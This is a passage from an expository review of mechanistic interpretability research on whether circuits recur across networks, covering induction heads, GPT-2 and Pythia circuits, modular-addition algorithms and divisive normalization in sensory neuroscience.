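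"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports an experiment that changed some models' architecture to let each head blend the key at one position with the key at the previous position. This does the job of the previous-token head without a separate layer. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. At least in small models, this result is hard to explain if induction heads merely form at the same time as whatever causes in-context learning.

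Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time from their small models, in more than 50,000 ablations. In the models that had only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In models that also had layers of neurons, removing a head might disturb neurons that depend on it, so the results were harder to interpret. They ran no ablations on their large models because doing so would have taken too much computation. They graded their strongest evidence for each claim as follows.

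| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that a shared mechanism is the simplest explanation for why every measurement looks similar in small and large models. The paper adds that large models sometimes behave very differently from small ones, and that other combinations of heads might become important as models grow.

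Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. Damage to a model's ordinary prediction leaves more room for earlier text to improve its predictions, so the score can rise because the model has become worse.

The evidence that induction heads exist in many models is much stronger than the evidence about how much they contribute. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes replications by two outside researchers. Tom Lieberum found heads that met the behavioural definition in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, another family of public models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a more demanding test on two-layer models. His team replaced a previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token, which recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. Replacing an induction head's attention with a simple version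 of the rule recovered about 65% of the loss from removing that head. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the attention's contribution unexplained.

### Do induction heads do the same work in larger models?

In-context learning also commonly means few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites, followed by an eleventh word whose opposite the model has to supply. Yin and Steinhardt tested which attention heads few-shot learning depends on in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters.

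Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output carries a compact summary of the task. Adding that summary to a model's activations can make it perform the task without any examples. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

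The induction heads were the top 2% of heads by induction score, and the function vector heads were the top 2% by function vector score. In seven models, the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five, only 5% to 15% of induction heads were also function vector heads. However, the two scores were correlated. In most of the models, heads in either group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's score.

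This correlation can confound an ablation study. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without regard to their function vector scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Earlier studies may therefore have attributed to induction heads in general an effect that came from a few heads in both groups.

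The result reversed on the older measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token and the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. So the two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Induction heads help models predict long texts, but larger models seem able to learn a task from examples without most of their induction heads.

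In the smallest model, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot learning, but the advantage of function vector heads grew with model size. Yin and Steinhardt argue that this challenges strong versions of universality. The result challenges the claim that a circuit is equally important in every model, but not the claim that induction heads form in every model. Their method couldn't test the second claim because it selects the top 2% of heads in each model, whether or not any of them performs induction. In the smallest model, which has 48 heads, the top 2% is a single head.

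Yin and Steinhardt also tracked attention heads through training. Many function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, two models could pass through the same stages but have different heads when researchers compare them.

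### Indirect objects in GPT-2

The other circuit that researchers have compared closely across models completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022. It has three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has already appeared.
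2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the end of the sentence.

The researchers tested each step by path patching, a form of ablation that changes the signal along one route through the network. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy in which only the names were changed, to three different names chosen at random, so that no name appeared twice. They then inserted one head's output from the altered run into the original run, but only where it fed a chosen later component. If that route matters, the model's preference for "Mary" falls.

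Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, as cited in Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

Induction heads also serve other tasks. They help models complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, one head passed the induction test with random tokens and also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another induction head helped sort pairs of words into four categories, such as a month with an animal or a colour with a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the right category.

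This kind of reuse resembles a canonical computation in the brain more than a match between two models does, because one operation serves several problems within a single system. It also means that the name "induction head", which refers to one test the head passes, may leave out much of what the head does. The same is true of name-mover heads, since nobody has described what they do across ordinary text.

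### The same task in Pythia, across training and size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia, a family of language models, using models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had released 154 snapshots of each model from a training run of 300 billion tokens. For each snapshot, Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it.

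The parts of the circuits appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens of training in most models, and name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion. The models began to perform the tasks at the same time or just afterwards.

Individual heads didn't keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series such as the days of the week, lost that role while a head six layers later took it over. The model's performance hardly changed, so other heads must have compensated.

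Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm stayed the same despite these changes. For each of the three steps, they divided the effect of ablating heads of the expected type by the effect of ablating every head that could influence that step. They ran this test at every snapshot of Pythia-160M once the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the snapshots of the larger models. These ratios were generally above 50%, were above 70% for the final step, and never shifted sharply when individual heads changed roles.

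This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist while the parts that carry it out change. But a score of 50% means that half of the effect at that step comes from heads that don't fit the description. The scores would also stay high if heads of the right type began to use a different method that passed the same tests. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models did. Circuits in larger models also generally had more components.

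Tigges and colleagues point out that all their models came from one family, with the same architecture, training data and setup, and that harder tasks might allow a wider range of algorithms. Their results are therefore evidence of recurrence across sizes of Pythia and snapshots of each model, but not across language models in general.

### Where GPT-2 and Pythia differ

The Pythia and GPT-2 circuits both contain name-mover heads, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, but they differ most clearly in their copy-suppression heads. These heads lower the probability of a token that the model is about to predict and that has already appeared in the text. They make GPT-2 perform worse by lowering the probability of "Mary", but make Pythia perform better by lowering the probability of "John".

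The heads may well follow the same rule in both models. According to Tigges and colleagues, the input to these heads in Pythia already predicts both names strongly, and the heads suppress the one that appears more often. "John" appears twice, so suppressing it helps. Removing such heads would therefore improve performance in GPT-2 and damage it in Pythia, even if the heads compute the same thing. The difference would come from the input they receive from earlier parts of each network.

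Sun and Toneva compared the GPT-2 and Pythia families directly, using a score that is high when the similarity of two models' activations does not distinguish their methods. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. The low score between families agrees with the differences that others had found by tracing the circuits. Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small scored higher than the other cross-family pairs, and Sun and Toneva could only guess at the reason.

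The low score between families may not mean that their circuits differ. GPT-2 and Pythia have different training data and represent position differently, which might make their activations hard to match even if their circuits agreed. A useful control would be to compute the score on a task for which path patching had shown that both models use the same circuit. If the score were still near 0.13, it would reflect a general difference between the families rather than a difference in circuits.

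All of these comparisons use models with at most 13 billion parameters, and most of the models have far fewer. They also rely on tasks that small models can do, so they don't show whether much larger models from different developers share circuits for harder problems.

### Five ways in which circuits may correspond

These results make "the same circuit" hard to define. Pythia-160M used the same algorithm with different heads at different times, while GPT-2 and Pythia used similar heads with different effects. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes along which circuits in two models may correspond. He borrows the idea from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells in different brains by their genes, connections and activity. The table shows his axes applied to induction heads.

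| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | meet the same test of what they do | Found in many models of different sizes |
| Developmental | form at a similar point in training | Usually between 2 and 5 billion tokens |
| Positional | lie at a similar depth, counted in layers or as a fraction of the network | Mixed |
| Relational | connect to other components in a similar way | Usually paired with a previous-token head |
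| Configurational | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations | No known study |

Trott is more confident than the table about two of these. He writes that induction heads tend to occupy similar relative positions, but Olsson and colleagues found that they formed in the last layer of small attention-only models and mostly in the first half of the network in models with 24 and 40 layers. He also says that induction heads share their relations to other heads by definition. That holds for the two-head circuit with a previous-token head, but in pointer arithmetic, the induction head works with an early head that attends to earlier copies of the current token. The last row comes from his essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, where he says he knows of no configurational study of induction heads but may have missed one.

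Trott thinks function is probably the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on another axis makes the claim more convincing, but less so if unrelated circuits would often agree on it too. Induction heads, successor heads and name movers all appear within roughly the first 10 billion tokens of training, so emerging at a similar time is poor evidence that two heads belong to the same circuit. Shared connections are stronger evidence because they constrain the steps by which a circuit works.

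### Previous-token attention in nine seeds

Trott tested two of the axes, development and position, on a very simple mechanism, attention to the previous token. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each trained from different seeds. At 16 points in training, he gave them English sentences from a collection of ten stories. For each head, he calculated the average share of attention from each token to the one before it.

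Strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. Across all seeds, sizes and snapshots, a single curve based only on the amount of training accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The correlation between two models' training histories averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

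Any two curves that start low and end high will be correlated, so these figures need a baseline. Suppose previous-token attention jumped from zero to its maximum in both models, but one snapshot later in one of them. If six of the 16 snapshots came after the jump in one model and five in the other, the correlation would be about 0.87. Real curves rise more gradually, which makes the correlation less sensitive to a delay, but 0.99 still suggests close agreement. The timing is imprecise, though, because the step number roughly doubles from one snapshot to the next up to step 1,000. A head that formed at step 520 would look the same as one that formed at step 990.

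Model size had a smaller but systematic effect. Previous-token attention began earlier in larger models, grew faster and reached a higher peak. The claim that this mechanism recurs across models can therefore predict how it should vary with size, as well as that it should appear.

Position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, which is still far from random. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Unlike the timing results, the position results also changed when Trott measured attention differently.

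Trott acknowledges that he measured where heads attend and did not test what they contribute. A head might attend to the previous token and copy nothing useful from it. The experiment therefore shows that an attention pattern appears at about the same point in training across seeds and sizes, but not that it belongs to the same circuit each time. The timing fits the induction circuit, which needs a previous-token head first, but his snapshots and those of Tigges and colleagues are too far apart in training to show which head forms first in Pythia.

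### What an ablation can and can't show

Suppose removing the induction heads from GPT-2 and from one of Olsson and colleagues' small models makes both equally bad at completing repeated text. This would show that induction heads matter in both models, but not that they work the same way. The result could be the same even if GPT-2's induction heads used pointer arithmetic and the other model's used a previous-token head.

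Classifying heads only by the effect of removing them can also make heads that follow the same rule look like different components. Copy-suppression heads seem to follow the same rule in GPT-2 and Pythia, but removing them should have opposite effects in the two models on the choice between "John" and "Mary".

Even an ablation with no effect is ambiguous. If two heads do similar work, the model may still perform well if either one is removed, and the remaining heads may change their output to compensate. Pythia-160M could still do the task after one of its heads stopped acting as a name mover during training. Removing only that head after 30 billion tokens would have had little effect, although it had been important earlier.

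Physiologists who blocked GABA could distinguish the fly's mechanism from the cat's only because they tested whether a mask still suppressed responses, the specific effect expected of inhibition, and not just whether responses changed. The two methods of induction can be tested just as specifically. If an induction head relies on a previous-token head, replacing the previous-token head's output with its average should stop the induction head from attending to the right token. If it relies on pointer arithmetic, that ablation should make little difference, but changing the copied position from 1 to 2 should make it attend one token too late, to "met" rather than "Byron". Running both interventions on many models could show how many use each method and whether any use both.

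## Small networks trained on arithmetic

Researchers can train a hundred artificial networks from chosen starting points on the same data and compare the results neuron by neuron, which neuroscientists can't do with brains. If mathematicians already understand the task's solutions, researchers can also work out which solution each network learned.

The most studied task is modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock because 7 + 8 = 15, and 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

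### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

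Nanda and colleagues found that the activity in every part of the trained network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For example, each hour on a 12-hour dial takes up 30°, so adding 7 and 8 means adding 210° and 240°. The total is 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of 3.

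The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, and combines these using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum, which is 1 for the right answer and less for every other answer.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the runner-up would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several circles. On a circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers are k steps apart, so each circle puts different wrong answers next to the right one. When the network adds up the scores, only the right answer has scored high on every circle.

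The main network used five frequencies. Five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in its outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs clearly worsened its performance, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. Researchers have not explained any circuit in a language model this completely.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm has to multiply quantities that depend on different inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, because the attention weights depend on the inputs and multiply whatever the head copies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without this ability. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. The networks with fixed attention also learned the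 task, but they used a different method, which the researchers named the pizza algorithm.

This method averages the two points on the dial instead of adding their angles. On a dial with radius 1, the point halfway between 7 and 8 is at 225°, about 0.97 from the centre. Doubling 225° gives 450°, which is the same angle as 90°, or 3 on the dial.

Doubling works because the average points either at half the sum of the two angles or in the opposite direction, and both directions give the same result when doubled. For instance, the average of 1 and 11 points at 0°, while half the sum of their angles is 180°. Doubling either angle gives the position of 12, the right answer.

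A network can double an angle without multiplying. If the average has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 are approximately the coordinates of a point at twice the angle. For 7 and 8, x and y are both about −0.68, so the new coordinates are 0 and 0.97, a point at 90°. Units that replace negative values with zero can produce absolute values, since |x| is the sum of the outputs of two such units, one that receives x and one that receives −x.

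The method fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the dial. The average of 7 and 1 is the centre, which has no direction. The average of 8 and 2 is also the centre, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite cause trouble too, because the score for the right answer shrinks with the length of the average. The two formulas for the score of a candidate c are

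clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. In one of the networks with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each main circle, and the clock formula for about 75%.

Using several frequencies solves the problem of opposite inputs, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The same network used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 10 are 183° apart on the circle with frequency 3, so their average has a length of only 0.03. On the circle with frequency 17 they are 43° apart, so their average has a length of 0.93.

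When Zhong and colleagues reduced this network's representation of the numbers to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it got every pair of inputs wrong at certain gaps between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91%. A network with ordinary attention failed differently. With one circle its accuracy did not depend on the gap, and with three it reached 100%.

### Which networks learn which algorithm

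Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks whose attention ranged in strength from fixed to ordinary, and classified them using two measures. Distance irrelevance is low if the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. Gradient symmetricity is high if small changes to the two inputs' representations affect the output in the same way, which is generally not true of the clock algorithm.

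As attention became stronger, the networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch, probably because their other layers could do more of the computation. Some networks near the boundary may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

These results concern only networks that arrange the numbers in circles. Only 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy did so, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these for later, so many solutions to even the best-understood task in interpretability were not explained in their study.

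Among smaller changes, restricting a network's weights seems to matter less than changing the task from addition to multiplication. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers whose weights can take only two or three values tend to learn similar wave-based algorithms for modular addition, though noise makes them harder to read. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a few dominant frequencies typically indicated that a network had learned modular addition, while a bias towards either cosines or sines indicated that it had learned multiplication.

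### From dials to shuffled cards

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks. A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Turning a 12-hour dial by 7 hours and then by 8 is the same as turning it by 3. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, though the order of two shuffles matters.

Mathematicians can represent each operation in a group by a matrix, so that multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For turns of a dial, the matrices contain cosines and sines, and each frequency gives a different representation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer, a method that includes the clock algorithm as a special case.

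Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks on seven groups, with four seeds for each, and concluded that all of them used this method. Each group has a fixed list of basic representations, but the networks differed in which ones they used. The group of shuffles of five cards has six, apart from a trivial one. Most of the 50 networks trained on this group from different seeds used two of the six, but some used more, and none used the largest. The researchers had expected networks to use representations with smaller matrices more often, but found only a loose tendency to do so.

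"A Toy Model of Universality" concludes from this evidence that weak universality holds and strong universality does not. It compares the list of representations to a periodic table, with the seed determining which entries a network uses.

### A different reading of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated part of this experiment exactly but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six. They argued that the networks track where individual cards go instead of multiplying matrices.

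Suppose we want to know whether two successive shuffles of five cards move the first card to the last position. The first shuffle moves that card to one of five positions, and adds the number assigned to that position (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) to a neuron's input. The second shuffle moves whichever card is in one of these positions to the last, and adds the negative of that position's number. The total is zero only if the two positions are the same, which means the first card ends up last.

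All the shuffles that send a given card to a given position form a coset, a set made by combining every member of a smaller group with one fixed operation. Five cards and five positions give 25 such cosets, and knowing which ones contain a shuffle is enough to identify it. One neuron can't distinguish a total of zero from a negative total, so the network uses other neurons with different numbers to make that distinction.

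Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution lowered the average accuracy from 99.99% to 0%, because matching positions no longer cancelled. Reversing both signs left accuracy at 100%. They also made the neurons take the absolute value of their inputs instead of turning negative values into zero. The loss fell, which makes sense if all that matters is whether the total is zero, but the matrix account does not predict this result.

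They found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is just 1 or −1. They also proved that a network that counts shared cosets would produce outputs that correlate with those of the matrix method. Much of the earlier evidence therefore fits both accounts. In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed an account intended to unify the two, so the coset account may not be final.

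The new reading also changes what counts as variation between seeds. Stander and colleagues saw networks use the same kind of cosets in ways that would register as different representations in different runs. Under the matrix account, these would count as different circuits, although they behave identically. Some of the evidence against strong universality may therefore come from how Chughtai and colleagues described the networks.

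The bias could also be in the opposite direction. The group of five-card shuffles has 156 subgroups from which to form cosets but only seven basic representations, including the trivial one, so networks that count as the same under the matrix account could count as different under the coset account.

### One abstract algorithm for all the networks

By 2024, small networks seemed to be evidence against universality, because they appeared to use different methods for addition and for shuffles, and more than one method for addition alone. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that all these methods are versions of a single algorithm.

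They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, 7 + 8 modulo 12 can be found from the sum's remainders when divided by 3 and by 4, which are 0 and 3. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers with that remainder, and 3 is the only number from 0 to 11 in both cosets.

Exact cosets require a modulus with suitable factors. The number 59 is prime and has none, yet networks easily learn to add modulo 59. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, which are runs of adjacent numbers on a circle of a given frequency. A neuron that follows a cosine wave is active only on such a run. On their account, the neurons for each frequency narrow the answer down to a neighbourhood, and the right answer is the only number in all the neighbourhoods.

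They trained networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' transformer designs, and varied the modulus, the seed and the training settings. In the first layer of every design, the sum of a wave in one input and a wave in the other described most neurons well. In the simpler networks without attention, they could often replace the neurons in every layer with such sums and keep 100% accuracy. Describing the later layers of the transformers also required waves in the sum of the inputs, as in the clock algorithm.

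McCracken and colleagues also proved that if a network's scores are sums of cosines with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus for the right answer to score clearly higher than the others. By their formula, with a modulus of 59, five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that every other answer scores lower by at least a tenth of the right answer's score. Nine are enough for a modulus of 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

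One-layer networks that receive each number as a separate input, rather than through a learned representation, are an exception to this pattern. They use every available frequency, or 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or a learned representation reduces the frequencies used to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

The theorem also supports the abstract algorithm less than it seems to, because it assumes only that the scores are sums of cosines, and the clock algorithm as Nanda and colleagues described it already produces such sums. Logarithmic growth is therefore good evidence that networks add up cosines, but it doesn't favour approximate cosets over the older description.

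### Discs and doughnuts

Many of the same researchers directly addressed the difference between clock and pizza in December 2025. *On the geometry and topology of representations* compares the shape of the activity in four network designs trained on addition modulo 59. Two are transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention. One of the other two adds the input representations at the start, and the other keeps them side by side.

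Suppose each of the two inputs is a point on a circle. If a network keeps the points separate, the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because each point can move independently. If the network adds the points, the pairs fill a disc. The pizza algorithm averages them, which gives the same disc at half the size. The paper proves that first-layer neurons made of two waves will produce a disc if each neuron responds most strongly to the same position on the circle for both inputs, and a torus if the two positions are independent. Under these assumptions, the clock algorithm's circle can't appear in the input to the first layer of neurons.

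The researchers downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one labelled clock and the other pizza. In each network, the input to a group of first-layer neurons with the same frequency formed a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of its variation.

They then trained hundreds of one-layer networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. (The main text gives a total of 703 networks, while an appendix gives 703 of each design.) In both transformer designs, the two numbers were usually close together on the circle. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the transformer designs differed from each other by 0.02 to 0.03 and from the side-by-side design by about 0.2. They also counted the holes in the shapes, using 100 seeds for each design and depth. The results were nearly the same for the two transformers, mostly discs in the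 first layer and discs or circles after it. The side-by-side networks formed a torus and then a circle.

This is strong evidence that clock and pizza networks are more alike in their first layer than Zhong and colleagues thought, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm. An appendix reports that gradient symmetricity still separates the two transformer designs by 0.775, which its table labels a very strong difference but its text calls small. It also reports that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond partly to a wave in the sum of the inputs, as they would under the clock algorithm.

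The December paper's discs describe the input to the neurons, while Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of the summed angle in the neurons' output. Both findings could be true of the same network if its neurons turn the discs into circles. In that case, the clock account would be right about what the network computes but wrong about how much of the computation attention performs.

The paper also puts all four designs in one class, because flattening a torus can produce the disc. This result is nearly guaranteed for the two designs without attention, because once the inputs lie on circles, any weighted sum of their coordinates is a flattened or stretched torus. The transformers could have fallen outside the class, so finding them inside it is more informative.

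### When a more abstract description is a discovery

The same networks have counted as evidence both for and against universality, depending on how researchers described them.

| Description | Two seeds, same design | Clock and pizza networks | Addition and shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies or representations used | Often different | Often different | Not comparable |
| Steps from inputs to answer | Usually the same | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues | Different |
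| Shape of first-layer activity | The same | Nearly the same | Not compared |
| Abstract algorithm | The same | The same | The same, according to McCracken and colleagues |

Every row could be correct, but anyone can make two networks match by describing them abstractly enough. The most abstract description covers only their answers, so any two networks that solve the task share it. A shared description is informative only if a network could have solved the task without fitting it.

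By that test, the abstract algorithm is a real claim, but it is unclear how much it rules out. The definition of an approximate coset sets no limit on the length of the run, so a run could cover most of the circle. Any neuron that follows a cosine wave is active on some run of neighbouring numbers. The claim therefore depends mainly on whether the neurons follow waves, which McCracken and colleagues tested thoroughly in the networks they trained. A harder test would use the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found numbers arranged along lines or other curves. If the algorithm didn't fit those networks, it would be less universal than its name suggests, and if it fitted them only after another change of definition, we should wonder what it excludes.

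It also matters whether researchers chose the description before or after seeing the results. McCracken and colleagues report that they began with the hypothesis that networks learn the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem, and that early results showed a preference for frequencies that divide the modulus. They then noticed that networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that didn't divide the modulus, and that the two kinds of neuron behaved alike, so they loosened their description from cosets to approximate cosets.

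The paper presents the preference for exact cosets with a modulus of 66 as strong evidence for the abstract algorithm, even though that preference was part of what led the researchers to propose it. Revising a theory to fit the data is normal science, but the same data can't then test the revised theory.

A more abstract description can also leave out details that matter. Zhong and colleagues' single-circle experiment showed that predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether its scores depend on the gap between the inputs. The abstract algorithm does not specify this, but it is more useful than either of the older accounts for estimating how many frequencies to look for in an unexamined network. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair,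 but a programmer fixing a bug needs to know which data structure the program uses.

Normalization changed in a similar way, from a proposal about mutual inhibition in V1 to a claim about a computation that different circuits can perform. The equation was already in print when Olsen and colleagues tested it in the fly, and it could easily have failed, so this was not the same kind of retreat. The later additions to the equation are closer to the loosening of cosets, because they let the name "normalization" cover more cases.

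Researchers could give the abstract algorithm a test like the one in the fly. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, but their own experiments covered only modular addition, and they relied on Stander and colleagues' results for shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues had already trained networks on groups in between, including the rotations and reflections of a polygon with 59 sides. Researchers could set in advance how long a run may be and how closely a neuron has to follow it, then count how many of those networks fail the test.

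## Theoretical reasons to expect recurrence, and limits on proving it

A good theory of why a computation recurs would let us predict which unexamined brains and models should have it. Neuroscientists have such a theory for normalization, and some AI researchers have proposed one for the representations of large models. Other theoretical work shows that recurrence is hard to prove, because several explanations of how a network works can fit even a complete recording of it.

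### Why natural signals favour division

The theoretical argument for normalization starts from the efficient coding hypothesis, which Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow developed in the 1950s and early 1960s. Barlow argued that early sensory processing removes redundancy, so that each neuron's response is hard to predict from the others.

Linear filtering removes some of the statistical dependence in natural signals. When researchers searched for linear filters whose responses to natural images were as independent as possible, they got filters that resemble V1 receptive fields. The same search on natural sounds gave filters like those in the ear. But *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* points out that although linear filters can remove every ordinary correlation, they do little to reduce subtler kinds of dependence.

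Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, measured one of these subtler kinds of dependence. They passed natural images through two filters that covered different patches of the image and preferred orientations 45° apart. The first filter's response did not predict the sign of the second's, so the two were uncorrelated, but it did predict how large the second response would be. In a photograph of a face, both filters responded strongly around the eyes and weakly in smooth regions. White noise produced no such dependence, which shows that the dependence comes from the natural signals and not from the filters.

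Schwartz and Simoncelli described the link with a simple formula, in which L₁ and L₂ are the two responses:

variance of L₂, given L₁ = w L₁² + σ²

If w is 0.5 and σ² is 1, the second filter's response has a variance of 1 when the first filter is silent. When the first responds at 4, the variance is 9, so the second filter's responses are typically three times as large. If we divide the square of the second response by this variance, the result averages 1 in both cases, and the first filter's response no longer predicts its size. With many neighbouring filters, the divisor becomes a weighted sum of their squared responses plus a constant. This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 2 and a separate weight for each neighbour.

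Any animal that filters natural scenes or sounds will encounter this dependence, whatever its neurons are made of. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect the computation to recur, but not the mechanism. It may also apply to smell, since Olsen and colleagues found that normalization made neurons' responses less correlated in a simulation of the fly's antennal lobe.

### Predictions from photographs and sounds

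Schwartz and Simoncelli chose the weights that best described the dependence in a set of natural images and a set of natural sounds. They then kept the weights fixed and simulated experiments that physiologists had already published.

One experiment surrounded a grating in a V1 neuron's receptive field with a second grating. Recordings showed stronger suppression when the two gratings were parallel than when they were at right angles, as the model predicted. Edges in natural images tend to continue along smooth contours, so the responses of neighbouring filters with the same orientation depend more on each other, and the model gives these filters larger weights. Earlier normalization models gave every neuron in the pool the same weight and so predicted no difference.

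The model for hearing predicted that a second tone would suppress an auditory nerve fibre more when the tone's frequency was closer to the fibre's preferred one, which matched recordings from cats. The two models also reproduced how the V1 neuron's preferred grating size shrank at high contrast and how the auditory fibre responded to a wider range of frequencies when sounds were loud. In the models, each neuron has a fixed linear filter, and its tuning seems to change only because the divisor is also tuned.

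These results avoid the main weakness of curve fitting, because the many weights came from photographs and recordings of sounds rather than from neurons. Schwartz and Simoncelli still did some fitting, setting σ to match each cell's sensitivity and rescaling the model's maximum response. They compared the model with typical cells, mostly by the shape of the curves, and the effects were already known when they built it. Some of the auditory effects also appear in the vibration of a membrane in the inner ear, before any neuron responds.

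*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* later found that features of similar orientation normalize each other most. This also fits the theory, and is roughly what we would expect from image statistics.

### When is division the best code?

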